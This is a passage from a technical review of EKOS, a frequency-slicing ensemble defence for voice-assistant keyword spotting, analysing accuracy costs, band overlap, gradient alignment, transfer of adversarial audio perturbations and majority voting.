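A test with real loudspeakers and microphones supports the conclusion only weakly. The team placed six devices, including laptops, phones and a tablet, in a laboratory 14.2 metres long and played command words with various kinds of background noise. Groups of five or seven sliced models matched full-band groups on clean words. But the team tested the sliced groups only on the unaltered versions of the recordings used in the attack tests, 90 for each type of attack. At 90% accuracy, a sample of 90 clips has a standard error of 3.2 points, so a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed.

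### Models tied to exact band edges

Ahmed and colleagues shifted the cut-offs by up to 200 Hz at run time to make them harder for an attacker to predict. The last column of the table shows that TC-ResNet8's loss of 14.3 points was typical. Two other architectures lost 13 and 14 points, while TC-ResNet2D8 lost only 4.5.

Lost information can't be the main explanation, because a random shift widens a band about as often as it narrows it. The shifts are also small. In the illustrative bank of 40 mel filters used earlier for the word "yes", raising the top of band 1 from 750 to 950 Hz lets about two more channels through, and moving an edge of band 5 by 200 Hz affects less than one. The largest effect comes from raising the lower limit of band 1 from 0 to 200 Hz, which empties about four channels and removes the fundamental of most male voices.

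Small shifts do this much damage because the empty channels outside the slice never vary during training, so large weights on them go unpenalised. When the filter's edge moves, one of these channels starts to vary with the speech, and the logarithm turns even moderate energy into a large step above the floor. The network then responds strongly to a signal it never learned to interpret.

It is unclear why TC-ResNet2D8 would be less sensitive. It treats the coefficients as an image with time along one axis and at first combines only neighbouring values, which might limit the loss in accuracy, but DS-CNN-M also treats them as an image and lost 14 points. In a version with seven microphones, TC-ResNet2D8 again lost the least, at 4.7 points, while the other three models lost between 8.6 and 15.9. Some of these figures look noisy, however, since TC-ResNet8 scored 4 points lower with seven microphones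 than with four even without any shift.

The obvious remedy is to move the cut-offs at random during training as well, so that channels near the edges are sometimes empty and sometimes full. Ahmed and colleagues don't report trying it. The fragility could also matter when nobody moves the cut-offs deliberately. A cheap microphone that responds poorly below 200 Hz changes the lower edge of band 1 in much the same way, so a model trained on recordings from better microphones might lose accuracy with it.

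### What narrowing cost in other defences

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) came closest to testing filter width in *DOMPTEUR*, which used a recogniser of whole sentences. They accept that attackers will always find adversarial examples, so they try to make those examples audible. They modified Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of word sequences, and trained it on about 81 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*.

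Their system has two filters. A band-pass filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. A second filter compares each point in the spectrogram with the threshold of human hearing at that moment, which includes masking by louder sounds, and sets the point to zero if

S ≤ H + Φ,

where S is the level of the sound, H the threshold and Φ a margin in decibels. At Φ = 0 the filter removes only what people can't hear. Higher values also remove faint audible sound.

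The mild filter settings hardly changed accuracy, measured by word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken). The unmodified recogniser had a rate of 5.90%. The rate was 5.55% with the band-pass filter alone and 6.10% with both filters at Φ = 0. With both filters at Φ = 14, it rose to 7.83%.

Here too, most of the added error came from a mismatch between training and test audio. The unmodified recogniser's error rate rose by 2.84 points, to 8.74%, on audio from which the second filter had removed the inaudible parts. A recogniser trained on such audio had an error rate of 6.50%, only 0.6 points above the original rate. This supports the decision in EKOS to train a separate model for each slice.

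Eisenhofer and colleagues attacked the system with full knowledge of both filters, trying to turn 50 sentences into "send secret financial report". They succeeded every time at Φ = 0, twice at Φ = 12 and never at Φ = 14. The two successful perturbations at Φ = 12 needed, on average, 24.33 decibels more energy than hidden perturbations against the unmodified recogniser, compared with a little over 5 decibels more at Φ = 0. In a listening study with 355 participants, people could easily tell the attacks on the modified system from clean recordings.

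A smaller experiment tested the band-pass filter alone at six widths, with 20 attacks on each. The last column of the table gives the level of the speech relative to the perturbation, averaged over short segments of the successful attacks. Lower values mean louder perturbations.

| Frequencies passed (Hz) | Width (Hz) | Word error rate on clean speech | Successful attacks | Speech relative to perturbation (dB) |
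|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300–7,000 | 6,700 | 5.90% | 18 of 20 | 7.82 |
| 300–5,000 | 4,700 | 5.94% | 18 of 20 | 7.55 |
| 300–3,000 | 2,700 | 6.40% | 11 of 20 | 7.27 |
| 500–7,000 | 6,500 | 6.50% | 20 of 20 | 8.45 |
| 500–5,000 | 4,500 | 6.33% | 17 of 20 | 7.90 |
| 500–3,000 | 2,500 | 7.09% | 12 of 20 | 7.39 |

Removing the frequencies between 3,000 and 7,000 Hz added half a point to the error rate, and removing only those between 300 and 500 Hz added slightly more. Each hertz therefore matters far more to accuracy at low frequencies, and the narrow low bands of EKOS are based on that assumption.

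The results for the attacker fit Ahmed and colleagues' argument fairly well. As the band shrank from 6,700 to 2,700 Hz, the total power of the successful perturbations relative to the speech rose by only 0.55 decibels. If the attacker kept that power inside the band, its level at each frequency rose by about 4.5 decibels. The attacks also failed more often. The comparison is useful because the 2,700 Hz band is about as wide as an EKOS slice.

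The evidence is still limited. The averages leave out the failed attacks, which would probably have needed the loudest perturbations, so the true increase may be larger. However, each attack stopped after at most 1,000 steps, and some failures might have succeeded with more. The band lay where speech is loud and masks added noise well, so a rise of 4.5 decibels there may be less audible than the same rise in bands 5 and 6.

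Narrowing the filter slightly has almost no effect on accuracy on clean speech, but it may not give much protection either. Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2021), in *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features*, trained small recognisers on spoken digits after removing frequencies above 7,000 Hz. They also tried slow feature analysis, which keeps only the combination of neighbouring samples that changes least over time. In the table, the error rate under attack compares the output with the attacker's intended digits, so a high value means that the attack failed.

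| Processing | Word error rate on clean speech | Error against the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79% | 10.46% |
| Low-pass at 7,000 Hz | 0.80% | 44.32% |
| Slow features | 2.28% | 43.50% |
| Both | 2.21% | 94.14% |

The low-pass filter gave four times the protection with no loss of accuracy, but Pizarro and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. Models trained on processed audio had almost no protection when the attacked recordings reached them unprocessed, so the benefit came from altering the perturbation after the attacker had computed it. An attacker who knows about the filter can allow for it from the start. When Eisenhofer's team did this against their own filters with a 7,000 Hz upper limit, 38 of 40 attacks succeeded. A 7,000 Hz low-pass filter would probably give very little protection against the same kind of attack.

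### A sweep that would measure the trade-off

Ahmed and colleagues don't report a comparison of different filter widths, so their results can't show whether slices half as wide would protect better or wider ones would protect just as well.

A sweep of filter widths should begin with single classifiers, because widening the bands in a full set of filters also increases their overlap, making it hard to separate the two effects. One could fix the centres of a low and a high band and vary their widths so that together they pass 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80% of the mel scale, with a full-band model for comparison. Three pairs of centres and five training runs per setting would require 95 models, which is feasible with a network as small as TC-ResNet8.

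Each model would need to be tested on clean speech, both as direct audio and in a fixed set of simulated rooms. With 3,081 clips and accuracy near 90%, the standard error for each model is about 0.5 percentage points, so two models would have to differ by around 1.5 points for the difference to be meaningful. Testing every model on the same clips and comparing the results clip by clip would detect smaller differences. Training half of the models with moving cut-offs would help separate the effect of a narrow frequency band from that of sensitivity to the exact cut-offs.

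The attack should compute its gradient through the filter and raise the cap on the perturbation until the classifier outputs the target word. The experimenter would record the perturbation's power and how far it exceeds the masking threshold, and would count failures at the highest cap instead of dropping them from the average. If the attack needs the same total power at either width, halving the filter's width raises the perturbation's level at each frequency by 3 decibels. If the attack needs 3 decibels less power against the narrower classifier, that advantage disappears, and narrowing the filter reduces accuracy on clean speech with no benefit.

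The listening experiments suggest testing another filter, with 16 thin bands spread from 250 to 8,000 Hz and the same total width as a two-band slice. If classifiers behave like human listeners, a classifier behind this filter would recognise words in clean speech more accurately. But the filter might also make attacks easier to hide, because the attacker would have to work in many thin strips of spectrum, with speech in the gaps between them to mask the perturbation.

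## Band overlap and the reach of a single perturbation

The two trade-offs that Ahmed and colleagues describe are closely linked. If filters pass a third of the spectrum on average, each frequency passes through a third of the filters on average. The nine EKOS filters pass 24,700 Hz in total, an average of 34% of the spectrum each, so a frequency chosen at random passes through an average of 3.1 filters. Rearranging the bands without narrowing them cannot lower that average, but it can change how evenly the overlap is spread across the spectrum.

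### Filters that share a band and filters that share nothing

At one extreme, if every slice contained 0 to 750 Hz plus one higher band, a single perturbation below 750 Hz would reach every model. If the models responded to those frequencies in similar ways, attacking nine of them would be only slightly harder than attacking one.

At the other extreme, no two filters share a frequency. If each filter passes a third of the spectrum, there is room for only three. The attacker can also make a separate perturbation for each model and add them together. They don't interfere, because each one leaves the other models' inputs unchanged.

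Adding perturbations together is less of a threat than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. Separate perturbations make the attack easier to compute, but their sum contains the energy of all of them, and the calculations below show that fooling several models this way takes a lot of energy. The better reason to allow overlap is that it provides more filters. Joining each low band to a different high band gives only three filters at a time, compared with the nine in EKOS, and a system that picks filters at random needs enough filters to choose from.

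### Counting the filters that one perturbation enters

In EKOS, each band belongs to three of the nine filters and no frequency belongs to all nine. Suppose a perturbation has energy in a of the three low bands and b of the three high bands. It misses a filter only if it misses both of that filter's bands, so the number of filters it enters is

N = 9 − (3 − a)(3 − b).

The paper does not include this count. The table applies the formula to the published band edges, assuming ideal filters.

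| Perturbation | Low bands | High bands | Filters entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone at 300 Hz | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tone at 5,000 Hz | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Both of these tones | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Edge overlap, 2,850–2,900 Hz | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Edge overlap, 700–750 Hz | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| All of band 2, 700–1,700 Hz | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Everything from 0 to 2,900 Hz | 3 | 1 | 9 |

A perturbation in the edge overlap at 1,650, 4,300 or 6,000 Hz also reaches six filters. One at 2,850 Hz reaches five because filter (3,4) contains both of the bands that meet there.

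A perturbation between 750 and 1,650 Hz, within band 2, enters three filters. One that spans all of band 2 also covers the overlaps with bands 1 and 3, so it enters all nine filters. Two tones at 725 and 1,675 Hz, one in each overlap, together also enter all nine.

A single edge overlap is enough to reach a majority of any odd-sized group of these filters. Every filter has exactly one of the low bands 1, 2 and 3. The overlap at 700 Hz reaches all filters with band 1 or 2, and the overlap at 1,650 Hz reaches all filters with band 2 or 3. Together they reach every filter, so at least one of them reaches at least half the group. At least half of an odd-sized group is a majority, so among five filters that overlap reaches at least three.

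The nine filters form 36 pairs, and the same edges leave only one pair, (1,6) and (3,4), with no common frequency. Of the other 35 pairs, nine share a low band, nine share a high band, and 17 overlap only at band edges.

Real filters increase the reach further. With the fifth-order Butterworth filter described earlier, a tone at 900 Hz would still reach a band 1 classifier at 37% of its amplitude, although it is nominally in band 2 alone. Moving the cut-offs at random also increases the overlap on average. If two devices independently shift the edges between bands 1 and 2 by up to 200 Hz, the overlap disappears in 38% of cases, but its mean width rises from 50 to about 95 Hz. A tone at 725 Hz would then have a 56% chance of entering each of its six filters.

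### Reaching a model and fooling it

A perturbation that enters a filter may still leave the classifier's answer unchanged. An attacker limited to a 50 Hz edge overlap has few independent values to change. A one-second signal of bandwidth B has about 2B of them, which comes to 100 for the overlap, 2,000 for the whole of band 2 and 16,000 for the full spectrum.

The classifier's features reduce this control further. In the illustrative bank of 40 mel filters, those near 725 Hz are about 175 Hz wide at the base. The overlap from 700 to 750 Hz lies between two neighbouring filter centres, at 676 and 764 Hz, so an attacker who uses only this range can change only two mel channels in each frame, and largely together. At 6,000 Hz the filters are more than 800 Hz wide, so the edge overlap there covers a small part of one or two channels.

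Still, two channels may have a disproportionate effect, because the logarithm magnifies faint tones and the MFCCs mix the channels. The attacker can also vary the tone over time. But a quiet tone at 725 Hz is unlikely to make six models at once mistake "go" for "yes", and Ahmed and colleagues don't report an attack restricted to the edges.

Some evidence from speaker recognition suggests that attacks confined to a narrow frequency band can succeed. *Vulnerability of Neural Network based Speaker Recognition systems* (Srivastava, 2024) describes an attack on a convolutional network that identifies speakers from mel spectrograms. The attack repeats a PGD-like gradient step but multiplies each change by a mask that is 1 inside a chosen frequency band and 0 elsewhere. It stops once the network predicts the intended speaker. Srivastava reports that changes within a small band were enough to switch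 the predicted speaker.

That network received the full spectrum, so restricting a perturbation to a narrow band doesn't make it harmless. But the result probably overstates the danger to EKOS. The attack edits the spectrogram directly, so it can set neighbouring values independently, which is often impossible with a real waveform. It also runs until the label changes, with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

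*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that image classifiers trained on perturbations from one of four equal frequency bands resisted attacks in that band. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks across a fairly broad range. A designer could similarly train each sliced model on perturbations in its edge overlaps. This might protect the most widely shared frequencies from attack without requiring new bands.

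### The energy needed to fool several models

The effect of overlap on an attack depends on how similarly the models respond to a perturbation. A linear approximation makes this precise. Suppose that for small changes, each model's score for the attacker's chosen word rises in proportion to the perturbation along one direction, the direction of its gradient. Let uᵢ be a vector of length 1 in that direction for model i. Let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model alone, measured by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the samples. The perturbation δ fools model i when

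uᵢ · δ ≥ r.

Assume that k models have the same r and that the gradients of every pair have the same cosine, ρ. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are orthogonal, or at right angles. Adding the k conditions gives

(Σuᵢ) · δ ≥ kr.

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the length of δ must be at least kr divided by the length of Σuᵢ. The squared length of that sum is k + k(k − 1)ρ, which gives

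‖δ‖ ≥ r · √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)).

A perturbation in the direction of Σuᵢ attains this minimum. The table gives the result as a multiple of r.

| Models to fool | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1 |

Attacking three models at once raises the perturbation's level by 4.8 decibels over an attack on one model if the models' gradients are orthogonal, but by only 1.8 decibels if the cosine between them is 0.5. When the gradients are similar, each added model helps the defender less, because the perturbation's size approaches a limit of 1/√ρ times its single-model size, where ρ is the cosine. At a cosine of 0.25, it never exceeds twice the single-model size, however many models the defender adds.

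Negative cosines would raise the required perturbation size above the values in the first column. With three models and a cosine of −0.25, the multiple is 2.45. At −0.5, the three gradients cancel and no perturbation can satisfy all three conditions. Cosines this negative seem unlikely for models trained on the same words, since the models would have to respond in opposite ways to the same change in a sound.

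The derivation also shows that the EKOS paper's condition, linear independence, is too weak. It requires only that no gradient is a weighted sum of the others. Three gradients with pairwise cosines of 0.99 are linearly independent, yet a perturbation that fools all three models need be only 0.3% larger than one that fools a single model. Under the linear approximation, independence even guarantees that a joint perturbation exists, and the cosines determine how large it must be.

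### How filters affect the cosine

The gradient of a sliced model with respect to the waveform contains only frequencies that the model's filter passes, because no others affect the model's output. By Parseval's theorem, the dot product of two signals can be computed by multiplying their spectra frequency by frequency and adding the results. If two ideal filters share no frequencies, every product is zero, so the two models' gradients are orthogonal. Room echoes don't alter this, because convolution with a room impulse response changes the strength and timing of each frequency but moves no energy between frequencies.

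When the filters don't overlap at all, the energy calculation holds without the linear approximation, because each part of the perturbation affects only one model. If the smallest perturbations that fool the first and second models have sizes r₁ and r₂, the smallest one that fools both has size √(r₁² + r₂²).

Models whose filters share frequencies can have similar gradients, but if a share s of each gradient's energy lies in the common frequencies, the cosine between two gradients can't exceed s. For example, suppose three models use filters (1,4), (1,5) and (1,6), and half of each gradient's energy lies in band 1. The cosine between any two gradients can then reach 0.5, and fooling all three models may take a perturbation as small as 1.22r, where r is the size needed to fool one.

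By contrast, filters (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6) overlap only at their edges. If the frequencies shared by each pair of filters hold 3% of each gradient's energy, the cosine between the gradients is at most 0.03, and a perturbation must have size at least 1.68r to fool all three models. The edge overlaps let a perturbation reach many models but make those models only slightly easier to fool together, unless the models rely heavily on those few frequencies.

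Such near-orthogonal sets can contain at most three filters. There are only three low bands, so any four of the nine filters must include two with the same low band. They must also include two with the same high band.

In the worst case for the defender, any of the nine models that share a band respond to it identically. If we ignore the edge overlaps and assume that each model divides its gradient energy equally between its low and high bands, each gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with four others and 0 with the remaining four. The same argument as before then gives a required perturbation size of r · √(9 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)), or 1.73r. An unequal division gives the same answer, because the cosines for a shared low band and a shared high band still have the same sum.

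In this worst case, fooling all nine models takes no more energy than fooling three that share no bands. If the models' gradients were orthogonal even within shared bands, the perturbation would need to be of size 3r. Ahmed and colleagues don't report the cosines between the gradients, so where EKOS lies between these values is unknown. Measuring the cosines would require only one gradient per model for each recording, and would test the design more directly than measuring how much bandwidth the models share.

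The models also differ in how easily they are fooled. When the gradients are orthogonal, the squared distances add up, so an attacker who needs to fool only some of the models would choose the weakest, and one robust model adds little protection if the attacker can leave it out.

### When the budget limits each sample

The calculation above measures total energy, but the attacks on EKOS limit the change to each sample. Under this kind of limit, orthogonal gradients don't guarantee that an attacker must make larger changes. A two-sample recording shows why.

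Suppose model A responds only to the first sample and model B only to the second. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. If fooling either model takes a change of 0.01, the attacker can fool both by changing each sample by 0.01, which stays within the same per-sample cap. Something similar happens in a real recording if one model is most sensitive near the start of a word and another near the end.

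Now suppose that A responds to the sum of the two samples and B to their difference. The gradients, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are again orthogonal. To raise A's score by 0.02, the attacker needs to change each sample by 0.01. To raise both scores by 0.02, the attacker has to change the first sample by 0.02 and leave the second unchanged. The cap on the change to any one sample therefore has to double, although the square root of the perturbation's energy grows by only 41%.

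For long gradients that resemble independent noise and are equally strong throughout the word, the cap rises by about √k, as the L2 norm does. Protection against a capped attack therefore depends on when during the word the models are sensitive, as well as on their frequencies.

PGD can also spread a perturbation into other bands, because it uses only the sign of the gradient at each sample. Taking the sign turns a smooth waveform into one that jumps between two values, which creates energy at new frequencies. If the gradient resembles Gaussian noise, about 36% of the power in one such step is distortion, and some of this falls outside the slice that the gradient came from. A perturbation computed for filter (1,5) can therefore have energy in bands 2, 3, 4 and 6 even with ideal filtering. This energy probably does little to the models that receive it, because it wasn't computed to fool them,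 and an attacker could filter it out to make the perturbation quieter.

### What image classifiers show about gradient alignment

Before EKOS, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) tested gradient separation on images in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. They trained groups of five classifiers together, with a penalty for similar gradients. The penalty is the logarithm of the sum of exp(cosine) over all pairs of gradients, which puts the most weight on the most closely aligned pair.

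They then attacked each group with perturbations computed on a separately trained group of the same architecture. Against an iterated attack much like PGD, the penalty raised accuracy on a set of small colour photographs from 8.6% to 67.7%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. A stronger attack, which averages the gradient over successive steps, reduced the penalised group's accuracy to 50.0%, and tripling the perturbation budget reduced it to 11.7%.

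These results concern transfer attacks, in which the attacker didn't know the target's parameters, whereas EKOS assumes that the attacker does. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposed a related measure, the gradient diversity rating, and found that it correlated with an ensemble's robustness. However, a correlation across image classifiers is limited support for a defence against adaptive attacks on audio.

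White-box tests in *TRS* (2021) exposed a serious weakness in the approach. The paper gives an upper bound on the probability that a targeted perturbation of L2 size ε, made for one model, also works on another:

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the models' average losses on clean data, ℓ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the target label on a clean input, and B is an upper limit on the length of their gradients. S is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs. β limits how quickly a gradient changes as the input changes, so a small β means a smooth model. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive.

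Changing S from 1 to 0 reduces the middle term only from 2εB to about 1.71εB. The curvature term, βε², can still make the bound useless. Two models may have gradients that are orthogonal at the original input but aligned a short distance away, where an iterated attack will find them.

The experimental results are consistent with this explanation. The table shows accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 for the handwritten digits and 0.01 for the photographs.

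| Training of the group | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| Orthogonal gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Orthogonal gradients and smoother models | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Later work accepts the need for smoothness. *LOTOS* (2024) notes that the method with both conditions outperformed its predecessors. But *LOTOS* and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) both still present the link between aligned gradients and shared adversarial examples as a hypothesis.

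Frequency slicing has an advantage over these training penalties. A penalty makes gradients orthogonal only at the training inputs, and an attacker can move away from those. Ideal filters with no common frequency keep gradients orthogonal at every input, so no perturbation confined to one slice can affect a model that receives only the other. This advantage applies fully to only one pair of EKOS filters and approximately to the 17 pairs that share only edges. The results in *TRS* suggest that models using the 18 pairs that share a whole band could look independent on clean speech and still be easy to fool together.

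### Whether attacks transfer between slices

Ahmed and colleagues tested transfer directly by computing perturbations for one model at a time, with 100 iterations of PGD and a budget of 0.05, and measuring how well each worked on other models. They present the results as four heat maps. If samples range from −1 to 1, this budget allows a loud perturbation, only 26 decibels below full scale. They report that the models usually did little better than random guessing at that level.

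Two of the maps compare nine architectures with the filter fixed, at (3,6) in one and (1,5) in the other. The remaining two compare all nine filters with the architecture fixed. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer poorly between combinations of slice and architecture, and they "conjecture that reducing the overlap" between the filters contributes to the poor transfer.

They are right to call the link between low overlap and poor transfer a conjecture. In the maps with a fixed filter, all the models receive the same frequencies, so low overlap can't explain poor transfer between them. Something else must reduce transfer there, and it may also do so when the filters differ.

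The difference between architectures may explain the poor transfer. *TREND* (2020) found that image perturbations transferred much less well when the source and target had different architectures, while different random starting weights had no effect. Another possible explanation is that adversarial examples transfer poorly in audio generally. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples for speech recognisers transferred poorly even without slicing.

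Selection may also have improved the results. Ahmed and colleagues say they searched exhaustively through the trained models to ensure low transfer. If they chose the combinations for low transfer, the maps describe the selected models better than they describe frequency slicing in general.

A fair test would hold the architecture fixed and compare three groups of filter pairs: those that share a low band, those that share a high band, and those that share only edges. It should also include pairs of models with the same filter but different starting weights. If overlap matters, transfer should be highest between models with the same filter and lowest between models that share only edges. The nine-filter maps contain most of these comparisons, but Ahmed and colleagues don't report an analysis by overlap.

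Training models on differently processed inputs does not by itself prevent adversarial examples from transferring between them. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) trained image classifiers on data altered by various reversible transformations. Adversarial examples made for the original model with a single gradient step still fooled the other models 49.53% of the time on average. A reversible transformation keeps all the information in the image, including the perturbation, whereas a slicing filter removes the part outside its bands and so has a better chance of blocking transfer.

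In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) come closer to testing this. They trained image classifiers on data containing only low spatial frequencies (broad shapes) or only high ones (fine detail). Using an attack designed to transfer well, they then measured how well adversarial examples transferred between these models and a model trained on complete images.

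Perturbations transferred less between the full model and the low-pass models, in both directions, as the low-pass filter became stronger. Perturbations made for the full model, however, worked on the high-pass models almost regardless of how much the filter removed, leaving accuracy at about 10%, 20% and 50% on three sets of images. Perturbations made for the high-pass models transferred less to the full model as the filter removed more.

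A likely explanation is that an attack on the full model spreads its perturbation over the whole spectrum, so some of it gets through any filter. An attack on a filtered model gains nothing from frequencies the model can't receive. For EKOS, low transfer from one slice to another is therefore weak evidence of protection against an attacker who starts with a broad perturbation. Bernhard and colleagues didn't measure transfer between the low-pass and high-pass models, so they give no figure for two separate slices.

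Even very low transfer wouldn't rule out a joint attack. Under the linear approximation, the smallest perturbation that fools model A, of size r, moves model B by only ρr. If the cosine ρ is 0.25, that perturbation would have to be four times as large to fool B as well. A perturbation computed for both models needs to be only 1.26 times as large. Transfer maps cover only attacks that ignore most of the models, and a white-box attacker has no reason to ignore them.

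### One perturbation through many low-pass filters

*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (Coda, Clymer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to the first extreme in the EKOS argument, in which every filter passes a common band. The researchers computed one perturbation meant to work on most recordings of spoken commands, whatever the word. They used the same public collection of commands as EKOS but kept only ten words, and they attacked a much larger network, a ResNet18 first trained on images.

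The method adjusts the perturbation's Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and timing of each frequency. The loss rewards wrong answers and adds a penalty wherever the attacked recording's spectrum exceeds twice the original's. This largely confines the perturbation to frequencies where speech is already strong. In a second phase of training, the penalty compares the spectra on a logarithmic scale, so it also controls the faint high frequencies.

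The perturbation also has to work in a continuous loop, starting at any moment during the word, so Coda and colleagues shifted it by a random amount at each training step. When the speech was 10 decibels louder than the perturbation, the perturbation changed 30 to 37% of the network's correct answers at every starting time they tested. A version trained without random shifts worked about as well when it started on time but changed less than 15% at all other offsets.

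To test filtering, they trained a separate classifier for each of several low-pass cut-offs and gave it recordings containing the perturbation, which they had computed only for the unfiltered network. They set the loudness of each attack so that all the attacks had similar success rates at a cut-off of 8,000 Hz. As the cut-off fell, their attack still succeeded at least 32% of the time. The success rates of the others, including a version without the penalty on the spectrum, fell from 40% to below 20% at cut-offs of 500 Hz and less.

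This roughly matches the overlap argument. Every low-pass filter with a cut-off of 500 Hz or more passes everything below 500 Hz, so a perturbation with enough energy there can reach every classifier that uses such a filter. Attacks that relied on high frequencies lost much of their effect when the filter removed those frequencies.

The experiment is less informative about EKOS because no frequency passes through all nine of its filters. A perturbation with a speech-like spectrum would still have energy in all three low bands, so part of it would enter every slice. It is uncertain whether that would be enough to fool the classifiers, because the part that works on a low-pass classifier might all lie below 500 Hz, a range that six of the nine EKOS filters remove. Testing the same perturbation on band-pass slices, one low band at a time, would settle this.

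Coda and colleagues count any wrong word as a success, which is easier to achieve than waking an assistant. Some of the errors may come from ordinary interference. Their filtering test does not rule this out, because it compares the perturbation with other attacks but not with random noise of the same spectrum.

A test on Deep Speech, a system that transcribes speech, compared the full attack with Gaussian noise at the same level. The speech was 5 decibels louder than the perturbation. The attack changed 50.5% of the correct answers, and the noise changed 48.3%. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the attack was not clearly better than noise at this volume.

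## Voting over slices and choosing them at random

A perturbation has to win a vote among several classifiers to wake an assistant protected by EKOS. The main assistant listens all the time with its own model. When it detects a keyword, it sends a request to the other devices over the home network. Each device runs its model on the audio it has just buffered and returns one label, and the assistant accepts the label with the most votes.

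The vote takes place only after the main assistant detects a wake word, so it can cancel a false activation but can't recover a wake word that the assistant missed.

### How many votes an attacker needs

Ahmed and colleagues assume that an attacker has to control ⌊l/2⌋ + 1 of l models, or three out of five. Three votes are always enough, but two are enough if the other three are all different. Suppose someone says "go" and the attacker wants "yes". If the five votes are "yes", "yes", "go", "no" and "unknown", then "yes" wins.

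Sliced models make enough mistakes of their own for this to happen occasionally. If each model is right on 88% of clips (the accuracy inferred earlier for a single slice), errors are independent and all wrong labels are equally likely, an attacker who controls two of five models wins outright about 6% of the time and ties for first place another 26%. Ahmed and colleagues don't give a rule for ties. An attacker could improve these odds by pushing the remaining models towards different wrong words, since causing any error is easier than causing a particular one.

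The remedy is to wake only when more than half of the models return the wake word. A product does this automatically if each model outputs only yes or no and the number of models is odd. In the tests with five Amazon Echo devices, for example, the group counted as awake only when at least three devices woke.

### Independent and shared mistakes

If five models are each right 88% of the time on clean speech and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

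Σ C(5,k) · 0.88^k · 0.12^(5−k), summed over k = 3 to 5,

which comes to 98.6%. If the models always fail on the same recordings, the vote is right only 88% of the time, like any one of them.

The accuracy reported for five sliced models was about 94%, so their errors overlap considerably. One explanation that fits the figures is that all five models fail on the same clips, about one in 17, perhaps because the recordings are poor, while their errors on the other clips are independent. In that case, adding more models would hardly raise accuracy.

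The Echo tests show how strong this dependence can be. The researchers played 985 phrases that they expected to be mistaken for "Alexa". Each of the five devices, tested offline, woke for between 22 and 44 of them. If the errors had been independent, three or more devices would have woken together for less than one phrase on average, but they did so for 21. All five were Amazon products, and a phrase close enough to "Alexa" to wake one was likely to wake others.

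The vote still helped. The average device had 34 false activations and woke for 59 of 69 genuine recordings of the word, while the group had 21 and woke for 61.

### Redrawing the filters

Slicing is meant to keep an attacker from deliberately causing mistakes that models share, and EKOS adds random choice to make such attacks harder. At intervals it sets itself, each device randomly picks one or more of the nine filters and an architecture for each. Ahmed and colleagues do not recommend an interval length. Nine filters and four architectures make 36 combinations, so five devices with one model each have 36⁵, or about 60 million, possible arrangements. A device can also shift its filters' cut-offs by up to 200 Hz, though this reduces accuracy on clean audio, as described earlier.

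The number of arrangements exaggerates the protection, because one perturbation can work against many of them. A more useful quantity is the chance that a perturbation reaches a majority of the filters in use. If it reaches m of the nine filters and l models draw their filters independently, this chance is

Σ C(l,k) · (m/9)^k · (1 − m/9)^(l−k), summed over all k greater than l/2.

| Filters reached | One model | Three models | Five models | Seven models |
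|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 9 | 33.3% | 25.9% | 21.0% | 17.3% |
| 5 of 9 | 55.6% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 62.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 66.7% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 82.7% |
| 7 of 9 | 77.8% | 87.4% | 92.4% | 95.2% |

Adding models reduces the risk only if the perturbation reaches each of them less than half the time. A tone inside one band reaches three filters, so more models help the defender. At most edge overlaps, a tone reaches six filters and more models help the attacker.

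A model that receives a perturbation may still give the right answer. Suppose an edge tone fools half of the models it reaches, independently of one another. Its chance of fooling any one model falls from six in nine to three in nine, and its chance of fooling a majority vote of five models falls from 79.0% to 21.0%. Whether extra models help therefore depends on how easily the attacker can fool the models a perturbation reaches, which the filter layout alone doesn't determine.

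The odds also change when a single assistant runs all the models, because it draws filters without repeats. If it draws five of nine filters, a perturbation that reaches three of the nine reaches a majority of the five 11.9% of the time, while one that reaches six does so 88.1% of the time. Avoiding repeats helps the defence when a perturbation reaches fewer than half of the nine filters and hurts it when the perturbation reaches more than half.

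A capable attacker would probably spread the perturbation over the whole spectrum and try to fool as many models as possible. If the attacker knows the filters of all five models, fooling three is enough. If the filters are drawn at random, an attacker who can fool the models behind seven of the nine filters succeeds 92% of the time. Under the linear approximation used earlier, fooling seven models instead of three requires a perturbation level 3.7 decibels higher if the gradients are orthogonal, or 1.5 decibels higher if their cosines are 0.25. The choice of architecture raises the required level further, but models that receive the same frequencies may well have similar gradients, which would limit the increase.

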